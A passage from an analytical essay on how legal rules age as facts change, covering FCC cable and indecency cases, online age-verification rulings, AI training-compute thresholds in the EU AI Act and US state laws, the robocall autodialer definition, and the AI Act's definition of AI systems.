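The FCC had earlier reached the 30% cap with a different calculation. In that version a channel needed access to only 40% of the market, but the FCC assumed that the two largest companies might both refuse to carry it. The court rejected this in 2001 because it saw no evidence that companies would refuse together. If only one company refused, the FCC's figures supported a cap no lower than 60%. The FCC then recalculated and arrived at 30% again, which suggests that it was looking for a way to keep that number.

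The recalculation also left out most of the effect of satellite television. Satellite's share of subscribers had grown from 18% to 33% in the six years before the FCC issued the new version, but the channel survival data covered only 1984 to 2001. Satellite competition mattered because a cable company that refuses a popular channel may lose customers to a rival that carries it. The FCC argued that people were reluctant to switch and that adjusting for competition would be "quite difficult". The court replied that almost half of satellite customers used to have cable, and that difficulty did not excuse the FCC for ignoring competition the court had told it to consider eight years earlier.

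The judges struck down the cap on cable market share, finding that cable companies "no longer have the bottleneck power" that had worried Congress in 1992. Comcast, which had brought the case, was the largest cable company, with 25% of the market (Yao, 2009, *Court rejects cap on cable market share*). The judges noted that antitrust law would still apply to Comcast.

The decision struck down the 30% cap but left in place Congress's instruction to set limits. Julius Genachowski, then the FCC's chair, responded that Congress had required such limits, according to Next TV's *Court Throws Out FCC's Cable Subscriber Cap*. Must-carry also survived, even though it was justified by the same bottleneck. Congress had imposed it by statute and the Supreme Court had upheld it, so a lower court had no power to declare *Turner* out of date. In 2025 the Supreme Court was still citing both *Turner* decisions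 as authority on intermediate scrutiny.

### Age checks on the internet

New technology can also make judges more willing to accept a rule. *Reno* protected online speech partly because of the limits of age-checking technology in 1997. The Communications Decency Act gave a defence to people who checked users' ages, but the Court found that in many cases no technology could keep minors out "without also denying access to adults".

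Congress tried again with a narrower law aimed at commercial websites. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Court continued to block enforcement because the government had not shown that the law would work better than filtering software on home computers. The justices acknowledged that their evidence about the internet was more than five years old, and said a lower court could reach a different answer with newer facts.

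Texas passed its own law in 2023, which requires commercial websites to check that visitors are at least 18 if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. Visitors can prove their age with a government ID or with records of transactions such as a mortgage. A site that breaks the law faces penalties of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors see the material. At least 21 other states had similar laws by the time the Supreme Court ruled.

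In *Paxton*, six justices upheld the Texas law under intermediate scrutiny. Thomas's majority opinion starts from the settled rule that states may keep minors away from material that is obscene for them, even if adults have a right to see it. Thomas reasoned that this power includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as asking for proof of age, as shops do for alcohol and pornographic magazines. He concluded that adults have no right to avoid an age check and that the burden on them is only incidental. In his view, the earlier internet laws were different because they banned speech outright.

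The opinion then describes how much the internet had changed. In 1999 two in five American households had internet access, most of them through a slow dial-up connection. By 2024, 95% of American teenagers had access to a smartphone. In 2019 one website, Pornhub, published 1.36 million hours of new content, or more than 150 years of viewing. Thomas accepted that the earlier decisions do not "cease to be precedential" because technology has changed, but concluded that they had not settled a question about conditions the justices could not have imagined at the time.

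Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that the internet had changed and that the need to protect children might have become more urgent. But she argued that new technology could affect only whether a law passes strict scrutiny, not whether strict scrutiny applies. She thought Texas's law might well have passed, since filters may be less effective than age checks, but that the state should still have had to prove that no equally effective method would burden adults less.

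The dissent also argued that checking ages online is more intrusive than in a shop, because a website receives information about a person's identity and viewing habits that it might sell or lose to hackers, while a shop assistant just glances at a card. The digital rights group EFF similarly argues that technology has increased the burden on adults and that the Court treated this as a reason for weaker protection. Thomas answered that websites have every incentive to protect their users' privacy, and that some pornographic sites had checked ages for decades.

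Kagan's approach deals with changed facts better because it would have required current evidence on whether filters protect children as well as age checks do, the technical question that decided the 2004 case. The answer may have changed since then. The majority did not have to decide this because intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive method, so the law could stand even if filters worked better.

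### What decided each outcome

The justices refused to extend *Pacifica* to telephones and the internet, which stopped a doubtful premise from spreading without overruling any earlier decision. As a result, broadcasters stayed under stricter rules than people who sent the same material by other routes. The old decisions can also still be put to new uses. Cameron (2024), in *It's Time to End the Zombie Reign of Red Lion Broadcasting*, warns that lawmakers who want to make social media companies carry particular speech could still rely on *Red Lion*.

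The 2012 *Fox* decision settled even less. It cleared Fox and ABC without deciding whether the Constitution allows the FCC to punish a single swear word if it gives proper notice.

*Comcast* was the only one of these cases in which judges threw out an existing rule because the facts had changed. Comcast had an easier task than someone challenging a statute under the changed-facts rule, because the FCC had to show that it had examined the relevant data, and its formula let the judges see which data were missing. In 2009, the justices applied the same kind of review to the FCC's indecency policy and upheld it. Kennedy noted that the FCC had based its earlier policy on its reading of *Pacifica*, not on findings about broadcasters or their audience, so it did not have to explain a departure from earlier findings.

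In *Paxton*, by contrast, the changed facts supported a new restriction. Thomas had objected in 2009 to limiting speech on the basis of transitory facts, but protections for speech can rest on them too. *Reno* relied partly on the lack of a good way to check ages online, and that part of its reasoning weakened as age checks improved.

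## Thresholds set in training compute

Most laws aimed at the most powerful AI models use training compute to decide which models they cover. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois use 10^26. These thresholds rely on a proxy, like the 50cc engine limit for British mopeds. The premise is that a model trained with more compute is more capable, and so more likely to cause serious harm. This is broadly true of models trained in the same year with similar methods, but much less true of models trained several years apart.

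### Why lawmakers chose computation

Researchers had found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the computation used to train a model and how well it predicts data it has not seen. Models that predict better are usually more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people are likely to depend on it.

Training compute also has practical advantages, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) described just after the EU and the United States had adopted the measure. A developer can estimate the figure cheaply before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. A cloud company can check the figure from the chips a customer rented, without learning how the model works. Because computation is expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small companies. A developer who cuts computation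 to avoid the rule will usually end up with a weaker model, as long as training methods stay the same.

There are two common ways to count the operations used in training. The first multiplies the hardware's speed by its running time. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed, so reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 chips. The second uses the size of the model and its training data. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

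The AI Act applies its threshold to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It works as follows:

1. The developer adds up the computation used for training. An explanatory note in the Act says this includes pre-training (the initial run on a huge body of data), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.
2. If the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, or will exceed it, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks.
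3. The law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities", which it defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. This makes it a systemic-risk model.
4. The developer can try to show that the model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size.
5. If that fails, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking.

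The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users.

Heim and Koessler thought regulators should count only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model, so they saw little point in measuring it. Those figures soon became outdated. OpenAI built GPT-5 by scaling up the later stages of training on a smaller model, and used less training compute overall than for GPT-4.5, according to *AI software progress*, a collection of work by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. The AI Act's broader count has held up better, although it would still give GPT-5 a lower figure than GPT-4.5.

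### The thresholds and what happened to them

| Rule | Adopted | Threshold (operations) | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
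| US export rule (AI Diffusion Framework) | January 2025 | 10^26 | Obtain a licence before exporting certain models | Rescinded May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
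| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | 10^26 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

Both federal American thresholds ended for political reasons. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, as his party had promised during the campaign. The order's threshold of 10^26 had barely had time to become outdated. No developer had officially reported a model above it by July 2024. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model believed to have passed it was Grok-3, which xAI released the month after the order ended.

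The Commerce Department dropped the export rule before companies had to comply with it. The new administration objected to the rule's burden on American firms and its effect on relations with other countries. California adopted the same 10^26 threshold four months later, which suggests its lawmakers did not think the number itself had failed.

The EU's threshold has had longer to age because it reflects the models of 2023. It was still 10^25 in September 2026, although the Commission has the power to change it.

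### Two rates of change

Developers use more computation to train their largest models every year. They also learn to reach the same performance with less computation, which is called algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better data. Each trend ages a fixed threshold differently.

Suppose lawmakers set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP when the largest training run uses exactly that much. Epoch AI's central projection has the largest runs growing 4.6-fold a year, and a commonly cited estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year. Three years later:

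- The largest training run uses 10^25 × 4.6^3, or about 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 97 times the threshold.
- A model as capable as the original one needs only 10^25 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is a twenty-seventh of the threshold.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold now covers some models it shouldn't and misses others it should catch. A model trained with slightly more computation than the threshold uses about 1% as much as the largest, but the law still treats it as exceptional. Meanwhile, a developer can build a model as capable as those that first worried lawmakers with less than 4% of the computation, without having to notify anyone.

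Raising the threshold 97-fold to keep pace with the largest models would exclude ordinary ones, but it would also exempt more capable models. A model just under the new threshold would be as capable as one that needed 2,600 times the original threshold three years earlier. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would keep it at the same level of capability but cover many ordinary models. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, and only 156 of them met its criteria for a notable model.

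The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a real example of the second fault in January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), its R1 model seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. DeepSeek built R1 on a model called V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Epoch AI lists o1, but not R1 or V3, among the models it believes are above 10^25.

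Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on the purpose of the rule. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act as aimed at whichever models are the most advanced at the time, because its definition refers to the most advanced models without naming a date. On that reading, the threshold should rise. A rule against models that can do a particular kind of harm needs a falling threshold. Barnett makes this point in *The Closing Window* (2026) about a possible international ban on training dangerous models. If algorithmic progress lets someone train such a model below the limit, the limit has to come down, and the ban would probably become unworkable once a single consumer chip was enough to train one.

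Heim and Koessler add that a threshold meant to limit harm need not fall as fast as algorithms improve. Society may get better at defending itself, so that a model with the same capabilities poses less risk than it used to. This could happen, for instance, if AI helps fix security flaws more than it helps hackers exploit them. They also point out a probable confusion in the AI Act, which gives "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason to update the threshold. Cheaper chips let more companies afford 10^25 operations but do not change what a model trained with that many operations can do.

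### How fast is algorithmic progress?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ enough to change the meaning of the example. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers only the pre-training of models released between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Barnett works, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training. For each level of capability, the paper draws a line through the models that reached it with less computation than any earlier model. The median of these lines gives 16-fold progress a year, and a weighted average that relies on the analyst's judgement gives about 60-fold.

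At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year, based on experiments that hold the data and model size fixed. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was tenfold, with an 80% chance of the true figure being between twofold and fiftyfold. In 2025, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about fourfold, according to a collection of estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

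| Yearly progress | Source | Compute needed after three years to match a 10^25 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 4-fold | Amodei | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 4.6 × 10^19 |

At the lowest rate, the computation needed falls to a quarter in three years, and a small adjustment would correct the threshold. If the computation needed falls tenfold a year, after three years a single A100 running at full speed could do the training in about a year. At 60-fold a year, it would take less than two days. That last figure is hard to believe, which suggests that developers cannot keep up the highest rate for three years, even if they briefly managed it while catching up with particular models.

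Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Gundlach's figure excludes gains from better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also lists a threefold estimate from *The Price of Progress* (2025). That estimate is based on the falling price of running models, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition, so it measures something different from the similar figure by Ho and colleagues. MIRI's approach is the most relevant to a threshold because it measures how little computation anyone has needed to reach a given capability by any method. Its data are limited, though, and MIRI's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

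Some improvements also help large models more than small ones. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If this pattern holds at much larger scales, developers who train below a compute threshold benefit less from new methods than the leading companies do, and models fall below the threshold more slowly than the table implies.

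The growth of the largest training runs is better established. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Over three years, that range compounds to between 64-fold and 216-fold. Growth may slow after 2027, because about a third of the growth since 2018 came from training runs lasting longer, and Epoch AI thinks they may stop getting longer.

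The publicly known record has grown more slowly than this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. In September 2026, the largest training run Epoch knew of was still that of xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 24 times as much as GPT-4 and 50 times the EU threshold. Companies have probably trained larger models since then without publishing the figures. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Even at a third of its top speed, it could reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in under six hours.

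### How many models are over the line

The best public count, from mid-2025, is a list of 33 models that Epoch AI believes were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. To find them, Epoch AI looked through the largest developers' releases, the leading scores on common tests and the most-downloaded open models. Where it could, it calculated training compute from a model's size and training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. For many models it had to estimate compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

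Only one figure on the list, for Inflection-2, comes directly from the developer's announcement. Epoch AI labels nine of the 33 entries high-precision and ten speculative. It also named 22 other models that it thinks were below 10^25 but could not rule out. The true number of models above the threshold in mid-2025 was therefore probably between 20 and 55, and regulators relying on public information would not have known which models they were.

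Two forecasts from 2025 estimate how fast the number of models above these thresholds will grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Kumar and Manning (2025) expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 81. They assumed that the total computation used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that developers would use 40% of it to train released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They then divided that training computation among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

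Epoch AI started from the largest training run instead. It projected investment, chip performance and training time, then used past patterns to estimate how many other models would come close to the largest. It expected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its central estimate rises to more than 200 by 2030.

The forecasts broadly agree, but both use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they are not independent. They also count only new training runs, but a regulator might have to deal with many modified versions of the same model, which would raise the number. On the other hand, some models above the threshold will never be on sale in Europe, and others, such as video generators, may not count as general-purpose.

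Epoch AI's forecast for the start of 2027 is almost due, but there is no good public count to check it against. Kumar and Manning reported two models above 10^26 in April 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 still ended in mid-2025. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), published in the trade publication MLex in April 2026, reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months. That report fits the GovAI forecast but does not confirm it. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which should eventually provide a better count.

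The number of these models matters because officials have to oversee them. The Commission had 36 people in the unit that evaluates models when it gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If GovAI's median forecast is right and most of the models fall under the Act, each of those people would oversee four or five models by the end of 2028.

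### What training compute leaves out

A model's performance also depends on how much computation it uses when it answers. Reasoning models such as o1 work through a problem before they reply, and they can solve harder problems if given more time. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training compute. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute could perform like one trained with almost 10^27 FLOP, while staying below every general threshold in the table of rules above.

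Extra inference helps most with tasks that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods stop improving after a certain point. Ord notes that this point was moving quickly, since OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Ord was writing when reports suggested that pre-training had stalled at around the scale of GPT-4, but larger training runs followed, so training compute is still a meaningful measure. Still, Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, while training compute grew no faster than before. Some of that gain came from better training rather than longer answers, but a threshold based on training compute alone would have captured little of it.

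Adding inference compute to the threshold is difficult because, unlike training compute, it is not fixed once a model is finished and depends on what each user asks the model to do. A developer could not know before release whether a customer would someday use enough to put the model over the threshold. Ord considers a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 for models trained to make good use of extra inference. This is more practical, but someone would have to decide which models qualify. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the EU and British approaches with the revoked American order and finds that none attaches any duty to inference.

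Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of BERT's training computation. If the same ratio held for today's models, a company could copy most of the abilities of a 10^26 FLOP model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The AI Act's count includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so it covers part of the computation behind a distilled model. But the explanatory note does not mention the much larger amount someone else used to train the stronger model.

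Outsiders often do not know how much computation a developer used. Epoch AI expects its "confident" estimates to be right within a factor of 3, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. The European and American thresholds differ by only a factor of 10. Regulators can ask the developer, but they have no independent way to check the answer (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Cloud companies hold records that could help, but not when a developer uses its own data centre. Outsiders can therefore verify training compute in principle but not yet in practice, although verifiability is one of the main reasons for choosing it.

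### The threshold as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept most of these faults. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the link between computation and risk was too unstable to regulate by, and that thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, which it can do without measuring risk accurately. They argued that the developer's obligations can then depend on tests of the model itself. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold in a similar way. It requires a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess its risks, although passing that number does not itself make a platform dangerous.

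This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold covers harmless models, as long as being covered by mistake creates little work for the developer. The American order came close to meeting that condition because it mainly required reports. The AI Act requires more. A developer whose model passes 10^25 has to evaluate it and reduce its risks unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal, which also takes work to prepare. More of this effort is wasted as the threshold covers more harmless models.

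The defence is weaker for models that a threshold misses, because nobody looks at them a second time. The Commission can designate smaller models, but that helps only if it already knows which ones to worry about. Defenders can reply that new and unexpected capabilities usually appear first in the largest models. By the time a developer can match one of these with a twenty-seventh of the computation, regulators have had three years to study what it can do. This reply is convincing if the purpose is to discover unknown risks, but much less so if those three years showed that the model could help someone build a weapon, since many more people could then train such a model without telling anyone.

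A first filter therefore works best if the threshold rises with the largest models and other rules deal with dangers that regulators have already found. Many participants in the EU debate want at least the threshold to rise. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and Ansari's hardware study cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26.

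On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimated training compute above 10^26. Raising the threshold to that figure would have released most of the others, including two models from the French company Mistral that Epoch AI puts at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25. But the threshold would have needed raising again, because at 4.6-fold growth a year, the training compute of the largest models increases tenfold in about 18 months.

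### Rank, users and revenue

Lawmakers could avoid having to keep updating the threshold by defining it relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. They expect it to capture about 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold grows faster each year. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the relative threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

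A relative threshold would keep the workload steady, but a developer could no longer tell from its own records whether the law applied. The answer would depend on the largest training run by any rival, which may be secret. One company could also release its competitors from the rule by training a model 10 times larger than theirs, even though their models would be no safer. The second fault would become permanent because the threshold could only rise.

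Another idea is to adjust training compute for algorithmic progress to get "effective compute". A model would count as large if older methods would have needed a lot of computation to match it. This deals with the second fault directly, but someone has to choose the test on which two models count as equal, and developers can run it only after training. The measure then has most of the drawbacks of testing capabilities. Estimates also range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold, so the figure would be easy to dispute.

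Training compute does not measure how many people use a model. In October 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published six outside studies on the AI Act, one of which proposes "reach" as a sign of systemic risk. Lead authors Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy argue that an unremarkable model can harm society if millions of people use it every day, for instance by spreading the same bias or misinformation. Under their plan, as summarised in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, developers would report each month how many people use a model, both directly and through other companies' products, and those with only a few thousand users would be exempt.

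The AI Act already lists user numbers among the criteria for designating a model, and it presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use one. Better training methods don't make a user count outdated, because it measures how widely a model is used. But the count is available only after release, and it misses dangerous models that have few users or that a company uses only internally. For harms that come from wide use, it would work well alongside a compute threshold, but it would be a poor replacement for one.

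In California and New York, the main duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes this combination for New York. Revenue is easier to check than training compute because it appears in company accounts, and inflation erodes a revenue threshold far more slowly than algorithmic progress erodes a compute threshold. Revenue also reflects a company's ability to pay for compliance. However, it is a poor sign of danger, because a start-up with wealthy investors can train a very capable model before it sells anything.

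The effect of a revenue test depends on how a law combines it with a compute threshold. California and New York require developers to meet both conditions, so the revenue test will exempt small companies as 10^26 operations become affordable. This eases the first fault, but the laws still miss a capable model trained with less than 10^26 operations, even if its developer is one of the richest companies in the world. A law that covered developers who met either condition would catch that model, but it would also cover large companies whose models are of no particular concern.

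## Definitions tied to how a system is built

A definition that names a particular design can go out of date more suddenly than a compute threshold. Once engineers find another way to do the same job, the rule may no longer cover the activity that worried lawmakers. The American robocall law is a clear example, because the Supreme Court has ruled on its wording and Congress has still not changed it.

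### The autodialer

Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 1991, after widespread anger about telemarketing. The act bans calls to mobile phones and emergency lines from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, unless the person called has agreed. Each illegal call can cost the caller up to $1,500.

The act defines an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them. Such a generator makes up numbers, so a telemarketer doesn't need a list of customers. The definition was based on the premise that companies used these machines to call people in bulk. Marketers later gathered data on individual consumers and switched to predictive dialers, which can call or text specific people.

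Noah Duguid had no Facebook account, but Facebook kept texting him warnings that someone had tried to log in to one. Facebook's equipment sent the texts to a number stored in its database, so it didn't need to generate one. Duguid sued, arguing that the generator requirement applied only to machines that produced numbers, and that a machine that stored and dialled them also qualified.

In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Facebook. The Court held that a device is an autodialer only if it uses a number generator to store or produce numbers. It relied on the statute's grammar and on the harms Congress had in mind in 1991, when a generator could ring emergency lines at random or tie up a business by calling all its consecutive numbers at once. The Court also noted that Duguid's reading would cover virtually every modern mobile phone, since they all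 store and dial numbers.

Because the technology had changed, the narrow reading missed the equipment that telemarketers now used, while the broad one could have made ordinary people liable for using speed dial. Duguid also argued that number generators were a "senescent technology", likely to become outdated quickly. The Court answered that it could not rewrite the law to keep it up to date. As Shanor explains in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, the ruling left predictive diallers outside the ban unless they use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and left any update to Congress.

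Members of both parties promised to follow the decision's effects closely, according to Mintz's *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2021). A bill to widen the definition followed in 2022, but the 1991 wording remained in place. A Senate bill from April 2026, printed in the Congressional Record's *Protecting American Consumers from Robocalls Act* (2026), would add equipment that uses "a list of telephone numbers" and require that the equipment dial them "successively without human intervention". The second change would probably exclude people who use speed dial, but it again ties the definition to how the equipment works. A company could try to avoid it by having an employee press a button before each call.

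Most people who sue under the act now rely on its other provisions, as Steptoe's *Seventh Circuit issues first-in-the-nation appellate court decision* (2026) reports. One of these lets a person sue after receiving more than one unlawful "telephone call" within 12 months. In July 2026 a federal appeals court held that text messages do not count as telephone calls under this provision, according to Orrick's *Seventh Circuit holds texts are not ‘telephone calls’* (2026). The Senate bill, introduced three months earlier, would let people sue after a single call but keeps the words "telephone call". If other courts agree, the bill would fix the autodialer definition but people still could not sue over text messages under this provision.

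Another term in the 1991 act, "artificial or prerecorded voice", has aged much better. The act restricts calls that use such a voice but doesn't define either kind. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that the term covers AI-generated voices, including clones of real people. The agency reasoned that such a voice is artificial because no person is speaking, and nobody who commented on the question disagreed. Courts no longer have to follow the FCC's readings of the act in private lawsuits, but a federal appeals court had already described the term in much the same way in 2023. Because Congress had described what the listener hears, the term still applied after the equipment producing the voice had changed completely.

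### Telecommunications or information

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 shows that a definition can avoid naming equipment and still depend on how engineers build things. The Act regulates companies that offer a "telecommunications service" much more strictly than those that offer an "information service". A telecommunications service carries information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content", and its definition applies "regardless of the facilities used". An information service lets people store, process or retrieve information.

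The distinction assumed that carrying information and doing things with it were separate services. Broadband carries data between points and also lets people retrieve and use information online. The FCC treated internet access as an information service for almost 20 years. It dropped that classification in 2015, restored it in 2018, and dropped it again in 2024, which allowed it to stop broadband companies from blocking or slowing websites. In *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), the Sixth Circuit rejected the 2024 change and held that broadband is an information service.

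Jamison (2026), who edited *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, reports that its contributors disagree about much of the act's legacy but agree that the internet, wireless networks and broadband quickly overtook its categories. But each of the FCC's reversals followed a change of president rather than a change in the kind of service broadband provided. The old distinction fitted the new networks so poorly that officials with opposite policies could each defend their choice.

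### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined an AI system partly by a list of techniques in an annex, even though the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) called AI a "fast evolving family of technologies". The list included machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods such as expert systems, and statistical approaches, as Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes. The annex also named search and optimisation methods. The Commission would have had the power to update the list.

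The table compares the proposal's definition with the final wording in the European Commission's *Article 3*. The Council working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) reproduces the proposal's definition.

| Part of the definition | 2021 proposal | Final Act | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing itself | "software" | "a machine-based system" | Clearly includes hardware and software working together |
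| How it works | "developed with one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | One general activity replaces the list of methods |
| Independence | Not mentioned | "varying levels of autonomy" | Adds a condition, but sets no minimum |
| Learning after release | Not mentioned | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Covers systems that keep learning and systems that don't |
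| Goals | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Covers goals that nobody wrote down |
| Outputs | Content, predictions, recommendations or decisions | The same four, in a different order | None |
| Influence | "influencing the environments they interact with" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | The ability to influence something is enough |

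The old list could cover too much. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales uses a statistical method to make a prediction, so it was an AI system on a literal reading of the list. The list could also have left out a new method until the Commission added it.

The final definition depends heavily on the word "infers", which is harder to apply than a list. The annex named expert systems, but a reader of the new definition has to decide whether a program that follows rules written by experts is inferring anything. An explanatory note in the Act helps by giving machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based methods as examples of techniques that allow inference, so the drafters still needed part of the list they had removed from the definition.

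ChatGPT, released in November 2022, easily fitted the 2021 definition because it used machine learning to generate content, so its arrival did not make the annex obsolete. The problems came from another part of the proposal, which did not name any technique.

### Systems without a single purpose

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It reserved its strictest duties short of a ban for uses such as education and law enforcement, and imposed much lighter duties on most others. These categories applied to any technique, which seemed likely to help the law last, but they assumed that a developer builds each system for a particular job.

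General-purpose models made that premise false within 19 months. The same model can suggest a diagnosis, write a poem and fix a program, and its developer doesn't know in advance which of these a customer will want. Lawmakers had not yet adopted the Act, so they could add a chapter on general-purpose AI models that applies however people use them. If the Act had already been in force, they would have needed to amend it through the full legislative process.

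This is good evidence that broad wording cannot make a rule work if its premise is false. However regulators interpreted "intended purpose", they could not have used it to decide what to do with a model that had no particular purpose. The case also weakens the view that lawmakers can make a rule last just by leaving out technical terms.

The purpose categories still work for some systems, and the final Act keeps them. A company that builds a hospital triage tool from a general-purpose model has made a system with a definite purpose and must meet the duties for that system. But the categories could not place duties on the company that trained the underlying model, even though that company is usually better able to test and change the model. Lawmakers had wrongly assumed that one company would both build the technology and choose its use.

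The new chapter also relies more on technical facts than the categories it supplements do, because it uses training compute to identify systemic-risk models. Lawmakers added the chapter to correct a mistaken premise about how the industry works, but its premise about computation will become less accurate.

### What counts as a general-purpose model

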